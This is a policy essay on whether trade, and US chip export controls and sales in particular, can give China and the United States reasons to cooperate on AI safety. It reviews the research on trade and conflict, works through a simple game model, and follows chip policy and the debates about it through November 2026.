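Trade can make both countries richer and still weaken one relative to the other, which is known as the problem of relative gains. Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe a model in which two countries trade now and may come into conflict later, and each divides its extra income between consumption, investment and arms. The smaller country gains proportionally more from the trade and spends a larger share of its gains on arms. The larger country remains richer and stronger, but its lead shrinks, and if the two are very unequal in size, it can lose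 more from this than it gained from trading. American opponents of chip sales have a similar worry about AI development rather than arms.

Theorists disagree about how often governments should turn down profitable trade for this reason. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) summarises the debate. Joseph Grieco argued that states hesitate to trade with potential adversaries. James Morrow concluded from a formal model that relative gains should rarely prevent trade, even between potential adversaries. Robert Powell argued that relative gains stop mattering once neither side can use its advantage to attack the other.

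Powell's condition suggests looking at what the traded goods can do. The United States has little reason to care whether China gains more from trade in children's car seats, but much more reason to care when the trade is in chips that can train a model for cyberattacks. Money from car seats could also pay for AI research, but that link is weaker and hard for the seller to trace.

Governments can also use other countries' dependence as a weapon, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponised interdependence". They argue that a government with authority over the hubs of a global network, such as the banking system, can spy on the countries that use the network or cut them off. Countries that see this happen to others have a reason to find a different supplier.

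Thoenig describes a dilemma for a country deciding whether to buy from a rival. Buying from the rival gives both countries more to lose from a conflict, which makes one less likely, but the country suffers more if one breaks out anyway. Buying elsewhere protects it from disruption but also removes some of its reason to avoid a conflict. Thoenig warns that countries could get into a loop where fear of conflict reduces trade and reduced trade makes conflict more likely.

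Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory, as Oneal and Russett explain it, holds that dependence on trade restrains a government only while it expects the trade to continue. If it expects an embargo soon, it has little to lose by fighting now, and it may even fight to secure the supplies the embargo would cut off. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite Japan before the Second World War, which tried to become self-sufficient in raw materials by conquering territory and then faced embargoes from the United States and other countries.

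Garfinkel and Syropoulos show that rivals who buy each other's goods have a reason not to damage each other's production, because doing so would make their own imports more expensive. Rivals who sell the same product to the same customers in other countries have the opposite incentive, since each can charge more if the other produces less. American and Chinese AI companies compete for foreign customers, so a growing world market for AI would not necessarily bring their governments closer together.

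Military budgets provide some evidence for this. Countries spend more on their armed forces when trade with their rivals is costly, and less when trade with their friends is costly. So the effect of trade depends partly on whether the trading partners are rivals or friends.

### What the statistical studies found

Most researchers in this field treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation. They ask whether pairs that traded more had fewer militarised disputes, in which one government threatens, displays or uses force against another. By convention, a dispute counts as a war once at least 1,000 people have died in battle.

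Oneal and Russett studied nearly 10,000 pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992. They measured each country's trade with the other as a share of its own GDP, and used the lower figure because the less dependent country is freer to use force. They also controlled for distance, shared borders, alliances, military strength, democracy and membership of international organisations.

Peace encourages trade, so peaceful countries would trade more even if trade did nothing for peace. To account for this, Oneal and Russett predicted each year's fatal disputes from the previous seven years of both trade and disputes. If past trade improves the prediction when the model already includes past disputes, trade is less likely to be only a by-product of peace.

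Oneal and Russett then calculated the risk for an imaginary pair of neighbouring minor powers. With little trade, the pair had a 0.86% chance each year of starting a dispute in which at least one soldier died. With a lot of trade, the chance was 0.58%, a reduction of 32%. For disputes of all kinds, the reduction was 20%. Trade reduced fatal disputes less than democracy in both countries (86%) or shared membership of international organisations (43%). They also found that a fatal dispute reduced trade by about a third in the following year.

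Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She used 14,341 observations from 1870 to 1938, which included 270 disputes. Low to moderate dependence made disputes less likely, but extensive dependence made them more likely. Trade was most likely to bring peace when the two countries depended on each other to a similar degree. She found no effect on wars, but the data included only 14, so she could easily have missed a modest effect.

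The two sides argued about methods for years. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) used data from 1950 to 1992 to respond to Barbieri's later work, and concluded that trade still reduces conflict. The difference in periods can't fully explain the disagreement, because Oneal and Russett's 2001 study also covers much of Barbieri's period. Gaps in the data may be another cause. In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett (1999) acknowledge leaving out most of the pairs that fought in the Korean and Vietnam wars because trade or GDP figures were missing. They argue that including these pairs would have strengthened their case, since most of them had no trade.

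A more serious objection is that disputes are not independent events. A single aggressive government can start disputes with several neighbours, and the data will record each one as separate evidence. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* re-examines the results with a model that allows for such links and for how close countries are to each other. Most of the statistical support for Kant's three influences, including trade, then disappears, although pairs of democracies still had fewer disputes.

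*Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer 2001) accepts that economic ties can prevent fighting but doubts that fear of losing trade is the reason. It argues that financial ties help governments show that they are serious. Suppose a leader makes a threat that causes investors to pull their money out, and repeats it the next day. The rival can see that the leader is willing to accept economic losses, and may offer a compromise before fighting starts. A leader who was bluffing would be more likely to back down when the markets fell. In the paper's tests, financial and monetary ties usually had a significant effect, while trade had a marginal effect or none.

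By the same reasoning, a government would show its concern about an AI safety problem more convincingly by blocking its own companies' profitable sales than by giving a speech.

Oneal and Russett also tested Copeland's theory by comparing three pairs of countries with the same level of trade at the end of seven years. One pair had traded heavily throughout, one had started with no trade, and one had fallen from twice that level. The third pair had the lowest risk, at 0.55%, compared with 0.58% for steady trade and 0.61% for rising trade, whereas Copeland would expect it to be in the most danger.

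Oneal and Russett's test is weak because, without a direct measure of what leaders expect, they had to assume that leaders expect past trends to continue. The test would count a government as optimistic if its imports were rising, even though it might be buying more because it expects an embargo.

Ito's results are the most relevant to the United States and China because he separated pairs of countries by political system. In data from 1976 to 2014, democracies that traded more had fewer disputes with each other, but the link was weak or almost absent when one of the two governments was authoritarian. Ito's explanation is that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't have to win elections, so it can ignore people who would suffer from a conflict. This seems too simple, since a party that bases much of its authority on economic growth also has reason to fear a trade collapse. Still, the average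 result across all pairs of countries may not apply to the United States and China.

Ito describes the effect as small even between democracies. In his model, doubling a pair's trade reduced the chance of a dispute by roughly 0.05 percentage points. That is not trivial as a share of the risk, since only about 0.4% of his observations involved a dispute.

He also tried to repeat an influential result by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, who found that trade between two countries reduces the risk of conflict while trade with everyone else increases it. He found the same pattern when he compared trade and disputes in the same year, but not when he used trade from four years earlier, as they had done. Thoenig's 2024 review builds on that work, so it is not independent support for the result.

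Garfinkel and Syropoulos conclude in their review that trade can either ease or worsen conflict between rivals. The review is a working paper that no journal had peer-reviewed, and much of it concerns models they helped build, but its conclusion fits the mixed statistical evidence. Trade between two countries probably reduces the risk of fighting a little on average, but the evidence is too divided to say how much. It also gives less reason to expect this effect between a democracy and an authoritarian state.

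### Why avoiding war is different from regulating AI together

In these studies, two countries that never threaten each other count as a success even if they agree on nothing. Joint regulation requires much more, because the governments have to choose a rule and make their companies follow it, perhaps for years, while each worries that the other is cheating.

Ordinary trade also doesn't deter dangerous AI development automatically, the way it may deter war. War disrupts trade even if no government decides to stop it, because ships and their crews are in danger. Oneal and Russett note that businesses cut back on their own or require more insurance, which raises prices and lowers demand. If a laboratory secretly trains a dangerous model, soybean shipments still arrive, and the sellers may never hear about the model. Trade would suffer only if a government found out and decided to restrict it.

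These researchers come closest to studying joint regulation in their work on international organisations. Russett and colleagues found that countries which depend on each other economically are more likely to join such organisations together. This is some evidence that trade encourages formal cooperation, but many of the organisations exist to manage trade, so we would expect trading partners to join them. The researchers also counted all memberships equally, however strong the organisation, so a body that publishes statistics counted the same as one that inspects weapons sites.

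The findings on war support the more limited claim that, if trade makes military crises rarer, it also makes AI talks less likely to end because of one. This could be valuable, since China has broken off earlier talks over unrelated crises. But it would not give either government a reason to accept a limit on AI.

### An illustration of when trade changes the choice

A simple game with invented numbers shows what trade would need to do to give rivals a reason to cooperate. Two governments each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. If both restrain them, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Without trade, racing is better whatever the other side does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

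Now suppose that trade is worth an extra *t* to each side, and that if either side races, both lose that extra value with probability *d*. The table shows one government's average payoff when *t* is 2.

| What happens | No trade | *d* = 0.75 | *d* = 0.25 | *d* = 0 (trade always continues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
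| Both race | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

A government that races alone gains 1 and loses an average of *d* × *t* in trade, so racing alone leaves it worse off once *d* × *t* is more than 1. When *d* is 0.75, the expected loss is 1.5, so a government that is sure of the other's restraint should also restrain its developers. It would still gain by racing if *d* were 0.25, because the expected loss would be 0.5. Trade that continues whatever happens makes both countries richer by 2 and changes neither government's choice.

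Even with *d* at 0.75, mutual restraint requires some trust. If the other side races, the trade is already at risk, so restraint saves none of it and leaves a government worse off by 1. Suppose a government thinks the other will restrain its developers with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth choosing if *p* × (*d* × *t* − 1) is at least 1 − *p*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/(*d* × *t*). With trade worth 2, the government must see at least a two-thirds chance that the other side will hold back. If trade were worth 4, a one-third chance would be enough. More valuable trade reduces the trust that cooperation needs but doesn't eliminate it.

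The trade must also matter enough to both sides. If it is worth 2 to one government and 1 to the other, the second government expects to lose only 0.75 by racing, so it will race. The first government can predict this and will race too. This result fits Barbieri's finding about countries that depend on each other to a similar degree.

In the game, the traded goods don't help either side race, but in reality advanced chips do. If buying them raised the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 5, *d* × *t* would have to be more than 2 for the buyer to do better by holding back. Even a buyer certain to lose trade worth 2 by racing would gain nothing by holding back.

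### Three questions to ask of each case

Three questions based on the game can help judge whether trade gave a government a reason to act more safely. A case that fails any of them may still show that trade made it easier to talk.

1. **Did the trade depend on conduct?** The evidence could be a written condition, or a record of a government changing what it sold because of what the buyer did. The tariff cuts announced in September 2026 don't qualify, because neither government's text tied them to AI. They belong in the last column of the table.

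2. **Could the seller see the conduct?** If the seller notices a violation only half the time, and stops selling in 75% of the cases it notices, *d* falls from 0.75 to 0.375. The expected loss on trade worth 2 is then 0.75, and racing pays again. Anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights, but the methods for detecting a secret training run are still immature. Trade could therefore support a promise about releases more easily than a cap on training.

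3. **Would the seller really stop selling, and only then?** Stopping costs the seller money, and it can't undo a model that the buyer has already trained. The buyer may reasonably expect exporters to talk their government out of it. The opposite problem is a seller that may stop even if the buyer behaves well, which is the situation Copeland worries about. If trade worth 2 has a 50% chance of ending when both sides restrain their developers and a 75% chance when one races, racing adds only 25 percentage points to the risk. That is an expected loss of 0.5, too little to deter anyone. To influence a rival, a government would have to convince it both that bad conduct would end the sales and that good conduct would preserve them.

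## Chip sales to China, and the dispute over using them as a bargaining tool

The United States has tightened, loosened and again tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China since 2022, but it has never publicly asked for anything on AI safety in return. When it allowed sales, it asked for a share of the revenue and a chance to test the chips. China's supply of chips has not depended on how it handles AI risks, so the trade has given Beijing no reason to act more safely. Officials, analysts and companies disagree about whether Washington should tie chip sales to AI safety, and about whether it should sell China more chips or fewer.

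### The controls and the sales since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips or to make its own. BIS justified the restrictions by describing the chips as "critical for military advantage". In its first rules, it used the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips as a criterion for restriction. In October 2023 it switched to performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, which also caught some weaker chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that BIS effectively extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop resellers from passing chips on to China.

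On December 2, 2024, sixteen days after the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, BIS published two more rules and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The US government considers organisations on this list a risk to national security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to sell them certain American technology.

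The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, the weaker chip designed for China, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. Fudan University reports that the restrictions left Nvidia with about $2.5 billion of H20 stock it could not deliver. The Chinese regulator made its complaint about backdoors within weeks of the July decision, so Beijing was now discouraging purchases that Washington allowed.

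Much the same happened with the H200, a stronger chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. The White House approved its sale to China in December 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Rules issued in January 2026 required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and the government took 25% of the proceeds as a tariff. By the Beijing summit in May, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each. Under the assumptions used in the earlier example of a training limit, 75,000 H200s could perform almost 10²⁷ operations in a year, so one buyer's allowance was nearly enough to reach that limit.

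Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May. Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to". Fudan University blames the American conditions on the sales, which it says raised fears of tampering and would have meant accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. Both explanations can be true, since Beijing also wanted to build up its own chipmakers.

The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. He puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips, a higher figure than Fudan University gives.

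Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. At about $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. The Vanguard USA cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Those would be worth $18 billion at the same price, so both figures can be right only if Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those sales. Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the Hong Kong figure is even roughly right, Chinese companies did order the chips and their own government held them up.

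### The rule of November 16, 2026

Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't buy. BIS released a rule to limit this three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

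A developer renting 750 chips for a year could perform about 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of the limit in the earlier example. It could rent small amounts from several data centres, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centres together if they share workloads, as they would in a joint training run. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

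China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China but did not explain why.

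| Date | Chip policy and sales | Official talks on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls | None |
| October 2023 | Tighter controls | Presidents agree a month later to hold talks |
| May to November 2024 | Controls remain in force | Geneva meeting, then the Lima statement |
| December 2024 | More controls; 140 additions to the Entity List | No second round |
| April to July 2025 | H20 sales stopped, then allowed | None |
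| November 2025 | One Entity List rule suspended in a trade deal | None |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales allowed, with conditions | None |
| May 2026 | About ten approved buyers; no deliveries | Leaders agree to restart talks |
| August to October 2026 | First H200 deliveries; $2.4 billion of sales in a quarter | AI Dialogue and incident channel agreed in September |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad; Nvidia stops shipments | Spoken understanding on military decisions |

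### What the sequence can show

Tighter controls have not stopped the leaders from making modest agreements. A month after BIS tightened the rules in 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, and Trump and Xi discussed military AI on the day the rule on renting took effect. Looser controls haven't been enough to start talks either. The two governments didn't agree to discuss AI again until ten months after Washington let H20 sales resume.

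The H200 approval is the step that best fits the idea that sales encourage talks, because it came five months before the Beijing summit. But by then China had received none of the chips and was itself holding up the purchases. The offer may still have helped as a sign of goodwill, but the trade truce and alarm about new models explain the timing of the talks at least as well.

These events are few and not independent. Good relations could lead a president both to approve chip sales and to hold talks, even if the sales had no effect on the talks. Domestic politics also affects the timing. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* connects the November rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, and notes that Trump often makes threats about technology before meeting the Chinese.

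A larger problem is that nobody has tried the policies the two camps recommend. China has never received large numbers of advanced American chips in return for safety commitments, and it has never negotiated while two years behind the United States. Neither government has accepted a limit on AI that required it to give up much. The record therefore gives some evidence about whether the leaders will talk, but almost none about whether China would show restraint in exchange for chips. It is also too early to judge the November rule, because Beijing could retaliate later, and if it quietly refused to schedule technical talks, that would look like ordinary delay.

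Washington has bargained with export controls before, but to obtain minerals. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to any subsidiary at least 50% owned by a listed company. The change could have affected tens of thousands of companies, according to *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025). China then announced new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. In November each side suspended its measures for a year, and Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes the suspensions as an exchange.

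That deal weakens the claim that national security controls are never negotiable, but it offers less support for the idea of trading them for safety commitments. China won relief by threatening the supply of something American manufacturers needed immediately, and it gave up only a restriction it had just imposed. A promise to test models more carefully would bring Washington a less immediate benefit and require more of China.

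### Whether China would bargain only from far behind

McGuire wants talks confined to AI safety, combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. He argues that Beijing fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with AI, so it won't accept limits on its own development while it thinks it can catch up. He expects that if tighter controls stretched the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, Chinese leaders would see American AI as a grave threat and accept limits on their own development in order to get limits on the United States. He thinks they would also keep their word, because Washington could use its better models to catch and punish cheating.

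His figure of eight months matches CAISI's estimate, but his figure of 2% for China's computing power is easy to misread because it covers only what China makes. Chinese developers also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. Fudan University reports that Chinese chips made up just over 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. If they also supplied 41% of the computing power, all the accelerators shipped in China would equal about 5% of American output. The true figure is probably higher than 5%, since Chinese chips are weaker on average.

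China also gets computing power by renting it abroad. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, estimates that the United States has about ten times China's total capacity. These estimates cover different years and measure different things, but they suggest that China could use perhaps 5% to 10% as much compute as the United States, rather than 2%.

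This correction partly supports McGuire's argument, because if most of China's computing power comes from foreign chips, closing the loopholes would remove a lot of it. People Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai said that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind and that Chinese developers still trained their leading models mainly on Blackwell-class hardware through partners abroad, a practice the November rule targets.

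But McGuire gives no calculation for a lead of 18 to 24 months. Heim points out that training one frontier model takes only a fraction of a country's compute, so China could concentrate what it has on a few models and serve fewer users. Graylin mentions congressional projections that China will make chips equal to the H200 by 2028. The rule may well lengthen the lead, but there is little basis for saying by how much or for how long.

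The claim that a country far behind will bargain is even weaker. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and McGuire himself writes that it has long refused substantive arms control. Being behind in nuclear weapons seems to have made China less willing to accept limits, since a limit can make an inferior position permanent. McGuire could reply that a small nuclear arsenal still deters an attack, while a country with inferior AI might have no equivalent protection. That is possible, but nobody has seen how a government responds to such a gap in AI.

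It is also unclear why Washington would restrain itself if it had a two-year lead. McGuire says that China would have little leverage in the negotiation. With worse models and fewer trusted inspectors, China would also find it harder to detect American cheating, which would give it less reason to sign. The plan seems best suited to rules that the United States would want anyway, such as preventing published models from helping with biological weapons, and poorly suited to a cap on training.

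McGuire's proposal for safety-only talks doesn't depend on any of this, and the Lima statement is a modest precedent for it.

### Whether a longer lead would be spent on safety

Anthropic makes a different case for tight controls in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published during the Beijing summit in May 2026. According to Domino Theory, a news site, the paper argues that if Chinese models catch up, American and Chinese companies will both feel pressure to release products sooner and will spend less time checking that they are safe, while governments will hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind". Anthropic also warned that smuggling, rented chips and distillation could narrow the gap to a few months.

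Anthropic would profit from the policy it recommends, because it sells models in competition with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and a chip shortage in China weakens them. The argument could still be right, and Anthropic's call in September for slower development is at least consistent with its claim that it wants time for safety. But the argument would be more credible with support from people who don't compete with Chinese developers.

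The argument is plausible for the company or country in the lead. A developer that expects a rival to match its model next week has a reason to skip a month of testing, while a developer with an eight-month lead has time to do it. But a lead over China doesn't remove the pressure from other American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete for the same customers even if every Chinese developer closed.

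The effect on the country that is behind could be the opposite. A Chinese developer two years behind has more ground to make up and fewer chips for testing, so it might cut more corners on safety. The pressure would ease only if the developer stopped trying to catch up, and a government that treats AI as a national priority is unlikely to allow that.

Whether Washington would use extra time for safety is a political question. Bessent told CNBC in May that the government was consulting Google and OpenAI about when they would release their next models, which suggests that officials were at least willing to discuss timing. But Trump refused in September to slow American development, and his administration wants to extend the lead. On this evidence, a longer lead would make it easier for the government to be cautious, but it probably still wouldn't be.

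Bessent doubted that "we would be having the same discussions if they were this far ahead", and said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was in front. The American lead may explain why Washington felt safe enough to talk, but it explains Beijing's interest less well. McGuire, who agrees with Bessent about the value of a lead, writes that China has long wanted such a dialogue.

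The timing is also a problem for Bessent's explanation. The United States was ahead in 2025 too, yet the two governments held no official AI talks that year, so its lead can't by itself explain why they agreed to talk in May 2026. Bessent could answer that new models with strong hacking abilities made the lead obvious to Beijing that spring. In that case the models' abilities would have mattered as well as the size of the lead, and China might have wanted to talk about them even if it had been only two months behind.

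Bessent has combined both approaches. He supported keeping the H200 as the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and his department helped write the November rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He is therefore in charge of the AI Dialogue and also partly responsible for the restriction that China most objects to. He could offer to relax it in the talks, but Chinese negotiators may doubt that he keeps the two subjects separate.

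### Whether denying chips makes technical talks harder

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks Anthropic ignored the diplomatic harm its proposal would do. Domino Theory quotes him as saying that a strategy which publicly blames Chinese progress on theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". He objects partly to the language. Washington could tighten a rule without calling Chinese engineers thieves, though it would still have to give a reason.

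Triolo's claim is about technical talks, and the two governments have held very few. Such talks need people to bring test results, describe failures in their own systems and answer questions, and a government can discourage this simply by giving its delegation narrow instructions. The Shenzhen summit, held just after the November rule, is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because presidents can agree on a sentence without help from engineers.

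The best evidence for his view is the Geneva talks, which the dispute over chips hindered. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except Taiwan. This probably affected what Chinese experts were allowed to say.

Triolo's argument suggests that the timing and wording of new controls matter. The United States could have kept the dispute out of the first meetings of the AI Dialogue by publishing the November rule a month earlier or later, though a delay would have allowed more rentals. The argument doesn't show that selling chips would make the talks productive. China might move on to its next complaint, and if Washington made a concession whenever Beijing was angry, Beijing would have a reason to stay angry.

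### Whether Washington could trade chips for safety commitments

According to Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls US controls on chip sales to China "an act of aggression" and says Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for an AI safety pact. He argues that the controls failed to stop China from building powerful AI, so the United States would give up less by loosening them than it thinks.

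This argument is awkward because if the controls have achieved little, China should not concede much to have them removed. But the evidence suggests that they have slowed Chinese developers, who complain about them constantly. That makes the controls worth more in a bargain and also makes loosening them riskier for the United States.

A bigger obstacle is that China could abandon the pact soon after the chips arrive. If it had already received 750,000 chips, Washington could stop future sales but could not get those chips back, and they would keep working for years.

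Renting could reduce this problem. Suppose the United States let a Chinese developer rent 10,000 H200s in Malaysia for as long as it ran an agreed test for biological weapons risks before publishing any model's weights. Anyone could see whether the company had published a model, and if it had skipped the test, the data centre could cut off its access within days. A supplier now needs a licence for a rental this large, and BIS decides applications case by case, so it could in principle attach such a condition. National Law Review's account of the rule mentions no safety conditions.

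The rule therefore restricts the form of access that would be easiest to use as leverage, but it also creates the licences through which Washington could use it that way. A developer could still train a dangerous model during its first year of good behaviour. Beijing might also forbid the arrangement. Fudan University says China is unlikely to build critical computing on supply chains it considers unstable or uncontrollable.

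China held up H200 chips that its own companies wanted, so offering more of them would probably not persuade Beijing to make a serious commitment. Blackwell chips might, but Washington is least willing to sell those. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the Beijing summit that it would be "dumb" to sell American technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States.

Nvidia has argued for selling chips to China without any such bargain. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The company has a financial interest in these sales, since China's share of its revenue has reportedly fallen from more than 20% to around 5%.

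Huang's argument was about American industry, and it applies to safety only if dependence on Nvidia would make China more careful. Triolo's observations in Shanghai are evidence of that dependence. He expects Moonshot to keep training its main models on Nvidia chips while it can get them, because Nvidia's software is mature and Moonshot's researchers work faster with it. But if sales were unconditional, this dependence would not give China a reason to be careful.

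Washington would also have to be willing to stop sales. In November, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's acting chief, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, a threat to cut off China is fairly credible while chips are scarce. It would become less credible if supply caught up with demand and Nvidia needed Chinese customers again.

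### Whether controls tie Chinese companies to the state

Export controls may also change how Chinese companies relate to their own government. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun 2026, Lawfare) describes a loop. When foreign chips become scarce, companies use more domestic computing, which the state subsidises. They build their software and working methods around it, which gives them more reason to follow the state's priorities. To meet the government's expectations, they acquire abilities wherever they can, including by distilling American models. Washington responds with more controls, and the loop starts again.

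The subsidies favour Chinese chips. A development zone in Beijing repays 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30% if it doesn't. That difference alone would hardly persuade a developer to accept much worse chips, but it matters more when better ones are hard to get.

Sun admits that the loop works only while domestic chips are good enough to train competitive models. If controls made the hardware gap too wide, companies would depend on the state and still fail. McGuire could accept Sun's whole account and reply that Washington should tighten the controls until China reaches that point. Sun thinks China had not reached it by May 2026.

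China's drive for self-sufficiency is also older than the chip controls. Graylin's co-author Kristy Loke traces it to 2018, when American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE led Xi to say that China could not get core technologies by buying or begging for them. Selling more chips now would probably not end such a long-standing policy, and Sun himself says looser controls would leave the subsidies in place. Investors seem to agree that restrictions help Chinese chipmakers. The day after BIS released the November rule, shares in China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, rose by as much as 9%, while Z.ai's fell by 6.8%.

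Closer ties to the state could help or harm AI safety. If Beijing agreed to a limit, it could more easily enforce that limit on companies that relied on it for computing power. But if Beijing wanted speed, those companies would find it harder to hold a model back. They would also have less reason to care about foreign customers, who may be part of the reason Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. So although Sun's argument is a good reason to doubt that controls weaken the Chinese system, it does little to show that they make Chinese AI more dangerous.

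### What the Chinese side asks for

Graylin ranked the requests he heard from Chinese companies and experts in Shanghai in July 2026 by how often and how strongly people made them. The most common request, ahead of chips, was for the United States to remove companies from the Entity List and its other sanctions and risk lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified, but Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, had accepted that its own listing was permanent.

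The people Graylin met also asked for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. They thought this would be easier to obtain than the machines that print such chips. The November rule made access harder by removing some of the ways a factory could show that a chip designed by a Chinese company was not restricted. His contacts also wanted to invest jointly in the United States and in developing countries, and they suggested that Beijing could restrain its exporters' fierce price competition.

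As a bargaining tool, removing a company from the list has advantages over selling chips. Removal would not by itself let the company buy Blackwell chips, because the controls on China as a whole would still apply. Washington could also relist a company that broke its commitments. Graylin proposes a conditional trial with a few non-sensitive firms. For example, a listed developer might publish the risk framework that the Seoul signatories promised and let outside testers examine each model before release. American officials could check both, and the benefit would go to the company that had to meet the conditions.

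Sceptics answer that delisting would give China real technology in exchange for goodwill. This objection is strong if a company is delisted in return for attending talks, but weaker if the company must do something that outsiders can verify. However, the list exists to deal with security threats. If a company is on it for helping the army, better safety tests would not remove that reason, so the trial could include only firms whose listing the United States was already prepared to reconsider. Washington might also add companies to the list just to have something to trade, and China might respond by restricting rare earth exports again.

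The Chinese side also has little trust in the United States. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials complained that the minerals were arriving too slowly, and then the November rule came out. Each government could then accuse the other of not keeping its side of the understanding.

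China's official position still raises American restrictions and the AI talks together. In October the Commerce Ministry protested against new American measures that kept Chinese AI products out of federal civilian agencies. In the same sentence, it asked Washington to lift its restrictions on Chinese companies and "make good use" of the AI Dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry did not make the talks conditional on lifting the restrictions or offer anything on safety in return.

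## Selling AI models across the border

The argument about trade in AI is mostly about chips, but Chinese developers also have foreign customers for their models, which makes models a separate test of whether trade encourages cooperation on safety. To keep those customers, a developer may have to satisfy foreign regulators and buyers, so one country's safety rules could spread to another without a treaty. So far, foreign buyers seem to have changed how Chinese developers release their models more than how they test them. Both governments have begun to restrict trade in models.

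### How rules could spread through the market

Suppose a Chinese developer earns a third of its revenue in Europe, and the European Union requires it to test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer must run the test or give up the revenue. Once it has paid for the test and trained the model to pass, it has little reason to maintain a more dangerous version for customers in China. Chinese users would then benefit from a European rule that Beijing had never accepted, an outcome lawyers call the Brussels effect.

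The effect is probably weaker for AI models than for cars or chemicals. A developer can cheaply add a filter to its European service and leave the model unchanged. If the developer publishes the weights, Europeans can run the model without paying it, so a regulator has less revenue to threaten.

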